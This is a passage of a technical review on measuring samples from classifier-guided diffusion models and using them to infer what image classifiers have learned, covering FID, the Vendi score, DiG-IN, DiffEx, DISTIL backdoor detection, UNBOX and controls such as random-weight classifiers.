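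One of their tests is especially relevant to studying a classifier. The two distributions differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and no metric passed. Someone studying a classifier may care about exactly one property, such as which side of the body the heart is on. A metric that averages over thousands of features can easily fail to reflect a difference in that property, so it is better to count it directly.

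In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) attribute many failures to hubness, the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. In one set of bedroom photographs, one generated image was among the five nearest neighbours of 64 real ones, many of them not closely related to it. A single such image can inflate coverage. At the other extreme, 20% of real ImageNet images were not among the five nearest neighbours of any other image in Inception-V3's feature space.

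One correction rescales distances so that every real image is equally far from its neighbours on average. For one ImageNet diffusion model, guidance appeared to improve both realism and coverage before this correction. After the correction, realism still rose but coverage fell, as expected when guidance concentrates samples on typical members of a class.

### Pairwise distance and the Vendi score

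Two other statistics measure the variety within a set and don't need reference images. The simpler one is the mean pairwise distance between feature vectors $f_i$:

$$D=1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(f_i,f_j)$$

*Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) uses the average similarity, $1-D$, to compare images generated from one prompt. $D$ saturates quickly as the number of distinct groups of images grows. If a large set consists of $m$ equal groups, with a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, then $D$ is close to $1-1/m$. Going from two groups to four raises $D$ from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

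Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that keeps growing. Choose a similarity function, or kernel, that gives every image a similarity of 1 with itself. Put all the pairwise similarities in a matrix $K$, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. The Vendi score is

$$V=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The kernel must be positive semidefinite so that none of its eigenvalues are negative. The score is 1 if the kernel gives every pair of images similarity 1, and $n$ if it gives every pair similarity 0. Friedman and Dieng therefore interpret the score as the effective number of different images.

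That interpretation needs care because features of different images rarely have a similarity of 0. If every pair among 1,000 images has a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score is only 63. The score is more informative when compared with that of an equally large set drawn from the target distribution, or of real images that the subject classifier gives the same label. A higher score is not always better, since a set of varied noise images can score higher than realistic photographs.

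The subject classifier's features are usually a poor choice for the Vendi score's kernel. All members of a feature fiber have identical features by definition, so a perfect fiber sampler would score 1 even if its images looked completely different.

#### Four rotations of 250 images

Suppose a set of 1,000 samples consists of 250 images, each in four orientations. The set contains at most 250 orbits, and fewer if some of the 250 images are rotated copies of one another. Assume they are not, and that unrelated images have similarity 0. If $s$ is the similarity between two orientations of the same image, each group of four contributes eigenvalues in the proportions $(1+3s)/4$ and three times $(1-s)/4$. The scores are:

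| Similarity between orientations | Vendi score | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 731 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 | 354 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.997 |

Every row uses the same images, so the fourfold difference in the Vendi score comes entirely from the kernel. The mean pairwise distance barely changes because each image has only three rotated copies among the 999 others.

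If orientation does not matter to the investigation, one can average each image's features over its four orientations, rescale the result to length one, and use cosine similarity. All four orientations then have the same feature vector, and the kernel remains positive semidefinite. The seemingly simpler method of taking the highest similarity over the rotations does not guarantee a positive semidefinite kernel.

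The duplicates also affect the hit rate. If the subject classifier is exactly invariant to rotation, 1,000 hits from 250 images provide only 250 independent tests. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 1.2%, not 0.3%.

### Which metrics track human judgement?

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) compares metrics with the human error rate, which is how often people are wrong about whether an image is real or generated. People make more errors when generated images are more realistic, so FID should correlate negatively with this rate and the other metrics positively. Each cell gives the correlation for the metric computed with Inception-V3 features, followed by the correlation with DINOv2 features. LSUN Bedroom and FFHQ are collections of bedroom and face photographs, respectively.

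| Metric | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | −0.96 / −0.98 | 0.37 / −0.76 | −0.15 / −0.93 | −0.61 / −0.50 |
| Precision | 0.86 / −0.71 | 0.17 / 0.74 | 0.16 / 0.49 | −0.27 / −0.08 |
| Recall | 0.81 / 0.94 | −0.15 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.98 | 0.59 / 0.34 |
| Density | 0.94 / −0.86 | −0.12 / 0.58 | 0.05 / 0.48 | −0.33 / −0.15 |
| Coverage | 0.98 / 0.97 | −0.13 / 0.81 | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.63 / 0.41 |

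Each dataset has only 7 to 13 generators, so a correlation must be roughly 0.55 to 0.75 in magnitude before chance is an unlikely explanation. Even so, the choice of features clearly matters. With Inception-V3 features, FID's correlation with human judgement has the wrong sign on ImageNet, and there is almost no correlation on bedrooms. The same distance computed with DINOv2 features agrees well with human judgement on three of the four datasets.

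Coverage computed with DINOv2 features correlates with human judgements of realism better than precision does, even though coverage is meant to measure diversity. This is probably because generators that produce more realistic samples also tend to produce more diverse ones. A correlation across generators therefore doesn't prove that a metric measures what it is meant to measure, and the correlation may not hold among samples from a single generator at different guidance scales.

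Salvy and colleagues also found almost no significant correlation between their neighbour-based metrics and human judgement using Inception-V3 features. With two generations of DINO features, a version of density that limits the influence of outliers, together with their hubness correction, had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms. No metric worked on faces. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of Fréchet distances, since a variant of FID had a correlation of about 0.70 with human preferences across 116 types of image distortion. But recognising blur and noise is easier than judging whether a clean-looking image could be real.

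Ristori and colleagues propose training a new classifier to distinguish one generator's images from real ones, then combining its accuracy and a measure of how strongly it responds to individual pixels into a score. The score correlated significantly with human judgement on all four datasets, including faces (−0.90). But it requires 50,000 generated images, which would take one processor 19 days to generate at the 33 seconds per image that plug-in guidance took in an earlier test.

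#### Judgements of diversity

People judge diversity unreliably unless they know which kind of variation to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of image sets with a known answer and asked which set was more diverse, in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*. Without a named attribute, people were right about 30% of the time for sets of four images and 27% for sets of eight, which is chance level. Naming the attribute, such as the colour of an apple, raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. Asking people to count the attribute's different values first raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9%.

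They then collected over 24,000 judgements of images from five text-to-image models. People judged the set with the higher Vendi score to be more diverse in about 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons with the largest differences. The score is therefore good for detecting a sampler that repeats itself but much less reliable for ranking two reasonably varied ones. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 87% agreement, but for written proposals rather than images.

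The kernel also matters in these comparisons. *GeoDiv* (2026) found that the Vendi score correlated moderately with variety in the main object but only weakly with variety in the background. This is a serious limitation when a classifier may have learned to use or ignore the background. *T-DIG* (2026) instead calculates the score with a kernel that compares images on one named aspect, such as lighting or pose, which fits the finding that people need a named attribute.

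*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 diversity measures on three properties: the number of categories, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three. The best overall was graph entropy, which measures the structure of a graph built from the feature vectors. The tests used simulated vectors and text, so the ranking may differ for images.

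### Fooling FID with Inception's own fibers

To find out what FID does not detect, Rousselot and colleagues sampled from the fibers of InceptionV3, the network used to compute it. They guided an ImageNet diffusion model to images whose features in the PyTorch version of InceptionV3 were nearly the same as those of real photographs. They then calculated FID with that version and with the TensorFlow version used in the original FID. For comparison, they calculated both scores for samples from DINOv2 fibers. They also used a separate classifier, ConvNeXt-L, to check whether the original photograph's class was still among the five most probable.

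| Samples | FID, TensorFlow version | FID, PyTorch version | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.21 | not reported | 95.62% |
| DINOv2 fibers | 28.34 | 29.68 | 81.24% |
| InceptionV3 fibers | 33.52 | 3.81 | 51.48% |

The baseline FID is for unguided samples from the diffusion model, and the baseline accuracy is for real ImageNet photographs.

The FID of 3.81 results from the method. Guidance brings each sample's features close to those of a real photograph, so the samples and photographs have similar feature means and covariances, which are all that FID compares. However, the same images score worse than unguided samples under the TensorFlow version of FID.

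Rousselot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the fibers have no concerning qualities and that this justifies using Inception for FID. This is hard to accept because, for almost half the samples, the original class is no longer among ConvNeXt-L's top five. The diffusion model's artefacts are unlikely to explain most of the fall in accuracy, because the DINOv2 samples came from the same diffusion model and kept an accuracy of 81%.

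The TensorFlow version of FID gave a value of 33.52, which suggests that the set of images changed in ways that the PyTorch value did not reflect. FID compares sets, not individual images, so it could stay low while accuracy fell if some beagles became basset hounds and an equal number of basset hounds became beagles. But the TensorFlow version should then have given a low FID too.

The samples were not exactly on the fibers. Their average fiber loss was 34.8, compared with 123.9 for the nearest other photograph, so they were still about 53% as far away as that photograph in feature distance. FID was very low even though individual images still differed in the network's features.

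The conclusion is easier to defend for ordinary generators, which nobody has optimised against Inception. The two versions differ by only 1.34 on the DINOv2 samples, so switching between them would rarely change a comparison. But similar scores from two Inception networks do not show that either one measures realism, and the human data for ImageNet suggest that Inception features measure it poorly.

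The experiment is a reason to avoid Inception-based FID for samples from a class region when the subject classifier is an Inception network or closely related to one. In that case, guidance towards the fibers already lowers the FID, so using it to check consistency would be circular. Computing the distance with at least two networks that were not used in sampling is safer. A large gap between the scores from the guiding network and an independent network is evidence that the sampler has exploited the guiding network.

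### What to report

A reader needs the following information to interpret the scores or repeat the experiment.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target distribution | The formula, including any exponent or tolerance, and whether the target allows samples with another label |
| Prior | The diffusion model and its training data, any text prompt or class label it receives, and scores for unguided samples |
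| Guidance scale | The value, how it changes during denoising, how many values were tried, and how the final one was chosen |
| Rejected samples | The number generated, the number discarded and the reason for each discard, with the hit rate before discarding |
| Seeds | The list of random seeds, whether anyone picked images after seeing them, and how many runs or orbits are independent |
| Evaluation networks | The exact versions and feature layers, any overlap with the subject classifier's architecture or training data, the reference images, and the values of $N$, $M$ and $k$ |

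## Inferring what the classifier has learned

If a classifier confidently labels a realistic generated picture of a waffle "waffle iron", that single result proves that the picture is in the class region. The generator, prompt and guidance used to make the picture don't matter, because anyone can run the classifier on the saved file. If slight blurring removes the label, though, the waffle probably did not cause the label.

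Most interesting claims go further than this. "The classifier mistakes waffles for waffle irons" is a claim about waffles in general, and "the classifier relies on the grid pattern" is a claim about a cause, so both require comparisons between sets of images. The hardest claim to support is that a classifier does not make some mistake, because the prior may never generate the inputs that would reveal it. Stable Diffusion, for example, does not associate the word "Clumber" with the Clumber spaniel. When Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) tried in *DiG-IN* to turn an image of another dog into one of a Clumber spaniel, the prompt produced a person, and optimisation did not produce the right dog. Such images cannot show how a classifier treats real Clumber spaniels.

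### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN optimises the inputs of Stable Diffusion so that the generated image minimises a chosen loss. Like DOODL, it backpropagates through the whole denoising chain to the starting noise, but it also adjusts the numerical encoding of the prompt separately at each of 25 denoising steps. The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. Over 15 updates, the optimiser can move away from that prompt and produce content that nobody has described in words.

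To compare classifiers $f$ and $g$, the method maximises

$$p_f(c\mid x)-p_g(c\mid x)$$

An ordinary picture of the class, such as a typical goblet generated from the prior, scores badly here because both classifiers recognise it. To score highly, an image has to contain something that the two classifiers treat differently.

Augustin and colleagues compared an adversarially trained vision transformer with an ordinary one. The images that only the adversarially trained network recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. This agrees with earlier evidence that such networks rely more on shape.

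They also tested a zero-shot classifier built on CLIP, which picks the class name whose text best matches the image. The search compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and found that CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", stone bridges "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search produced an image of the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. CLIP seems to respond to parts of a class name even when the image doesn't show the object that the full name describes.

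These findings are convincing because Augustin and colleagues checked them against real pictures. They searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web, and found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors, but few for "space bar". The ConvNeXt also gave some real waffles a high "waffle iron" score, so that error is not unique to CLIP. On ImageNet's validation photographs, CLIP labelled 14% of viaducts "steel arch bridge", an error that the generated images had first revealed.

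Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer produced much the same CLIP errors, which is good evidence that the errors come from CLIP. A disagreement alone does not show which classifier is wrong, and sometimes both are. For example, the ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet" and the transformer labelled them "red wine".

### Features from the background

A spurious feature often appears with a class in the training data but is not part of that class. DiG-IN tests for such features by starting from a real photograph, keeping the main object nearly fixed, and changing the background to raise or lower the activation of one of the classifier's internal units. In a ResNet-50, raising one unit's activation added sand around a fiddler crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the presence of sand.

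In a heat map, 86% of this unit's activation fell outside the crab, compared with 50% for a unit that earlier research had linked to the crab itself. Augustin and colleagues point out that their method inflates both figures, because the crab stays nearly fixed and most of any extra activation has to come from the background.

Their shark example is stronger because it shows that the classifier can give the label "great white shark" when there is no shark in the image. They started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator and increased a combination of features that earlier work had connected with water and the shark class. The surface of the water changed and the classifier's label changed to "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing like a shark had appeared. The example does not show which property of the water matters, since the optimiser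 could change colour, foam and waves at once.

### Testing a list of attributes

DiG-IN leaves people to put each finding into words. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, begin with the words instead. Their method, DiffEx, works as follows:

1. A vision-language model examines sample images and lists attributes from general to specific, such as "facial hair", "beard" and "goatee".
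2. A diffusion-based editor applies each general attribute to a set of images.
3. The classifier scores the edited images, and the method keeps the attributes with the largest effect.
4. The method adds more specific attributes to those it kept, and retains a combination only if it has a larger effect than the one it came from.

A collar made a cat-and-dog classifier considerably more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that dogs wore collars more often than cats did in the training data. The method can also find attributes that have a large effect only in combination. Changing just the lip colour or just the eye makeup in a portrait barely affected an age classifier, but changing both made it classify the person as much younger. The search may miss other pairs of this kind, because it discards attributes that have little effect on their own.

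How an effect is measured also matters. In the 2024 version, the influence score averages the size of the logit change in each image and ignores its direction. In the version published in 2025, Kazimi and colleagues first average the logits and then take the size of the difference. If an edit raises the logit by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the others, the 2024 score is 1 and the 2025 score is 0. The 2025 score is better for finding a consistent bias because random side effects of editing cancel out.

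In a test with 35 people, participants looked at edited images of birds and chose which of four attributes best explained the change. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx (an earlier method based on a GAN) and 53% with a heat map. But the DiffEx group also saw the attribute's name, which reveals much of the answer. The test measures whether people can identify an edit, and provides little evidence about whether the classifier uses the attribute.

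The quality of the edits is a bigger concern for the collar finding. Fifty other participants rated how well the edits left everything else unchanged, with an average of about 3.2 out of 5. An edit that adds a collar might also make a cat's face slightly more like a dog's. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can influence the classifier's score, and that their attribute list may be incomplete.

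### Recovering a planted trigger

With natural photographs, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a classifier has learned. Trojaned classifiers provide a test with a known answer. An attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and gives them a false label. The trained classifier behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, look for triggers by guiding a diffusion model with the suspect classifier. At each of 50 denoising steps, they follow the gradient of

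$$\log\frac{f(c_{\text{target}}\mid x)}{f(c_{\text{source}}\mid x)}$$

and add random noise to discourage patterns that work only at one exact setting of the pixels. They keep a pattern if the classifier gives it at least about 95% confidence for the target class. They then add it to other images of the source class and measure how far the predictions move towards the target. A planted trigger should work on many images, so a large average shift suggests a Trojan.

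DISTIL distinguished Trojaned from clean classifiers with an average accuracy of 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of attack. It averaged 81.5% on six rounds of TrojAI, another benchmark. K-Arm, an older method that searches for small patches, averaged 80.1% there and beat DISTIL in three of the rounds. DISTIL's clearest advantage was in the last round, at 80.4% against 61.7%. Its accuracy fell to 63.7% for object detectors, which also locate objects in the picture, but the next best method reached only 54.3%.

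Mirzaei and colleagues also changed the prior while keeping most of the method the same:

| Search | Average accuracy over six TrojAI rounds |
|---|---|
| Pixels only, with clean images available | 65.9% |
| Default diffusion model, with clean images available | 83.7% |
| Default diffusion model | 81.5% |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 79.7% |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | 76.5% |

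Switching to a second diffusion model as the prior makes a modest difference, while removing the prior lowers performance by almost 18 percentage points. The results therefore do not depend on one particular prior.

Detecting a Trojan is easier than recovering its trigger. The WaNet attack, for example, slightly warps the whole image, so it has no fixed pattern to recover. Adding the same pattern to every image, as DISTIL does, cannot reproduce a warp, but DISTIL still detected WaNet with 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pattern it finds can show that a classifier has a shortcut without resembling the attacker's trigger. The transfer test is better evidence of a shortcut than the pattern's appearance, and it applies equally to natural shortcuts.

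### Searching with words and probabilities

Companies often sell access to a classifier without revealing its weights, so users can't compute its gradients. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the classifier's output probabilities. A text-to-image model generates an image from a prompt, and the classifier scores it. One language model suggests how to change the prompt based on whether the score is rising and how much further it has to rise, and another writes the new prompt. The system also generates an image from each useful word in a high-scoring prompt and keeps the five words whose images score highest.

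The search stops after ten successful images in a row or 1,000 rounds. Each round takes 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a difficult class can take over four hours.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the words on 30 ImageNet classes. They measured how similar the words' meaning was to the true class name, on a scale where random words scored 0.03:

| Method | Access needed | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
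|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |

UNBOX does well on this measure given how little access it has, but the measure gives higher scores to answers that name the class. If a classifier recognised dog sleds by snow alone, "snow" would be the right answer but would score lower than "sled".

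Carnemolla and colleagues also used the method to look for spurious features directly. In Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, it identified "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. They used these words to divide the training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on the worst group. It reached 88.6% accuracy on that group, and a similar test on celebrity faces gave 90.0%.

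These results show that the words are useful for training, but they are weaker evidence that the original classifier used the background. The words came from captions of the generated images, and an image generator will often draw a duck on water even without a classifier. Counting how often "water" appears in captions of ducks drawn without the classifier would show how much of the finding comes from the generator.

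### What happens with a random classifier

As a more drastic control, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, ran DVCE, which edits photographs towards a new class, on several trained classifiers and on an AlexNet with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so any meaningful change must come from another part of the method.

Fifty photographs from each of six classes were edited towards a similar class, such as cheetah to leopard. Other trained classifiers then evaluated the results. The table leaves out the robust classifier that DVCE uses for cone projection, since its evaluation would not be independent. Each range covers the remaining classifiers.

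| Subject classifier | Subject gives target label, with projection | Judges give target label, with projection | Subject gives target label, without | Judges give target label, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 36–54% | 83% | 5–20% |
| Swin transformer | 90% | 41–64% | 71% | 6–28% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 38–43% | 98% | 6–10% |
| Random AlexNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

When cone projection was used, trained classifiers assigned the target class to about a fifth of the random network's images, although the random network itself never assigned that class to any of them. Without cone projection, the trained classifiers assigned it to almost none. The meaningful changes therefore came from the robust classifier.

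The gradient of a random network is nearly perpendicular to almost any meaningful direction, so cone projection mixes in some of the robust classifier's gradient at every step. Only that part builds up into spots or fur. Someone who saw only the finished leopard images might wrongly conclude that the random network had learned what a leopard looks like.

Väth and colleagues recommend discarding images that the subject classifier does not assign to the target class. This removes every image generated for the random network but only 5% of those generated for the ConvNeXt, and the remaining images can still contain spots supplied by the robust classifier. Subtracting the random network's 14–23% from the ConvNeXt's 36–54% would not isolate the ConvNeXt's share either, because the two classifiers' gradients interact differently for each subject.

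A text prompt can have the same effect as a robust classifier. DiG-IN starts each counterfactual by replacing the old class name in the prompt with the new one, so Stable Diffusion generates a first version of the new animal. In one example, the classifier gave this first version a confidence of 0.00 for "redbone", a breed of dog, and optimisation then raised the confidence to 0.99. Comparing the pictures from before and after optimisation shows more about the classifier than comparing the original with the finished picture.

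### Attributing a finding to the classifier

Together, these studies suggest that an investigator testing a suspected feature should write down the feature, the measure and the number of images before starting, because a large set of images will always contain some coincidences.

1. **Repeat with a random classifier.** Keep the architecture, prompt, helper networks and settings, but use random weights. Try several sets of weights, and keep all the images, since a random network may never produce the chosen label. A feature that is still common comes from the rest of the method.
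2. **Repeat with no classifier.** Turn off guidance and count the feature again. This gives its normal frequency under the prior and the prompt.
3. **Repeat with a second prior.** Choose a diffusion model trained on different data, because two versions of the same model may share the same habits.
4. **Repeat with a second subject.** The most useful choice is a classifier trained so that it cannot use the feature. An ordinary second classifier may have learned the same shortcut from the same photographs.
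5. **Confirm on real images.** Change only the suspected feature if possible, and compare the classifier's outputs.

The random classifier and the unguided run test different things. If a robust helper adds a feature, that feature will not appear in the unguided run, because turning off guidance also turns off the helper.

### Working through the collar example

Someone who wants to check whether collars make a classifier label cats as dogs must first choose a prior. With a prior for pets in general, many samples labelled "dog" will contain collars just because many dogs wear them. A prior trained only on cats avoids this, because every image labelled "dog" is then a mistake.

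Let $b$ be the share of cats with collars in unguided samples and $g$ the share among samples that the classifier labels "dog". If the sampler follows the cut-off prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$g=\frac{b\,P(\text{dog}\mid\text{collar})}{P(\text{dog})},\qquad 1-g=\frac{(1-b)\,P(\text{dog}\mid\text{no collar})}{P(\text{dog})}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging removes the overall error rate:

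$$\frac{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{collar})}{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{no collar})}=\frac{g/(1-g)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The following figures are invented to show how the comparisons work. For the random network, the last column compares only the frequency of collars with and without guidance, because the calculation uses all of that network's images.

| Run | Collars without guidance | Collars with guidance | Ratio |
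|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier under study, first prior | 20% | 60% | 6.0 |
| Random network, first prior | 20% | 21% | 1.1 |
| Classifier under study, second prior | 10% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Classifier trained with collars covered, first prior | 20% | 22% | 1.1 |

In this example, a cat with a collar is six times as likely to be labelled "dog" as one without. Collars are less common under the second prior, so the share of guided images with collars differs, but the ratio is the same. Guidance from the random network does not add collars, and neither does guidance from the classifier trained without them. If the random network had also produced collars in 60% of images, they would probably have come from a helper network.

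The ratio's accuracy depends on the sampler. A large guidance scale can exaggerate the ratio by concentrating the samples on extreme images. If the classifier mistakes cats for dogs often enough, it is safer to generate cat images without guidance and keep those that it labels "dog".

Even an accurate ratio does not prove that the collar causes the error, because cats with collars may more often be indoors or closer to the camera. To test this, the investigator can add a collar to each of 200 cat pictures and record how much the dog logit rises relative to the cat logit. The investigator should also make a sham edit that redraws the neck without a collar. If both edits raise the dog logit equally relative to the cat logit, the classifier is responding to traces of the editing. People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that the edited animals still look like cats.

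Editing images without a diffusion model provides another check. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that diffusion-based counterfactuals use one black box to explain another. For a scan labelled healthy, they find the most similar scan labelled diseased and a small set of its pixels that is enough for the classifier to give that label. They then shift the pixel values inside a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels until the label changes. In tests on brain scans and skin images, the edited images were closer to the originals than those made by generative methods.

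The equivalent here is to paste a collar from a real photograph onto each cat. This leaves the face unchanged, whereas a generator might also make it more like a dog's. However, the pasted image may look unnatural, and the classifier could be reacting to the hard edges around the collar. Pasting a plain strip of fur with the same outline would test for this.

The final test uses real photographs of the same cats with and without a collar, taken in the same place. Suppose that, out of 200 cats, the classifier labels 18 as "dog" only with the collar on and 3 only with it off. If collars made no difference, these 21 cats should split about evenly between the two groups, and 18 or more would be labeled "dog" only with the collar on in about one in 1,300 experiments.

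That result would show that collars cause some of this classifier's mistakes on cats like these. The classifier might respond to any coloured band around the neck, which photographs with ribbons or scarves could test. To find out whether the training data caused the bias, as Kazimi and colleagues suggest, one would count the collars on cats and dogs in the training set, then retrain with the numbers balanced.
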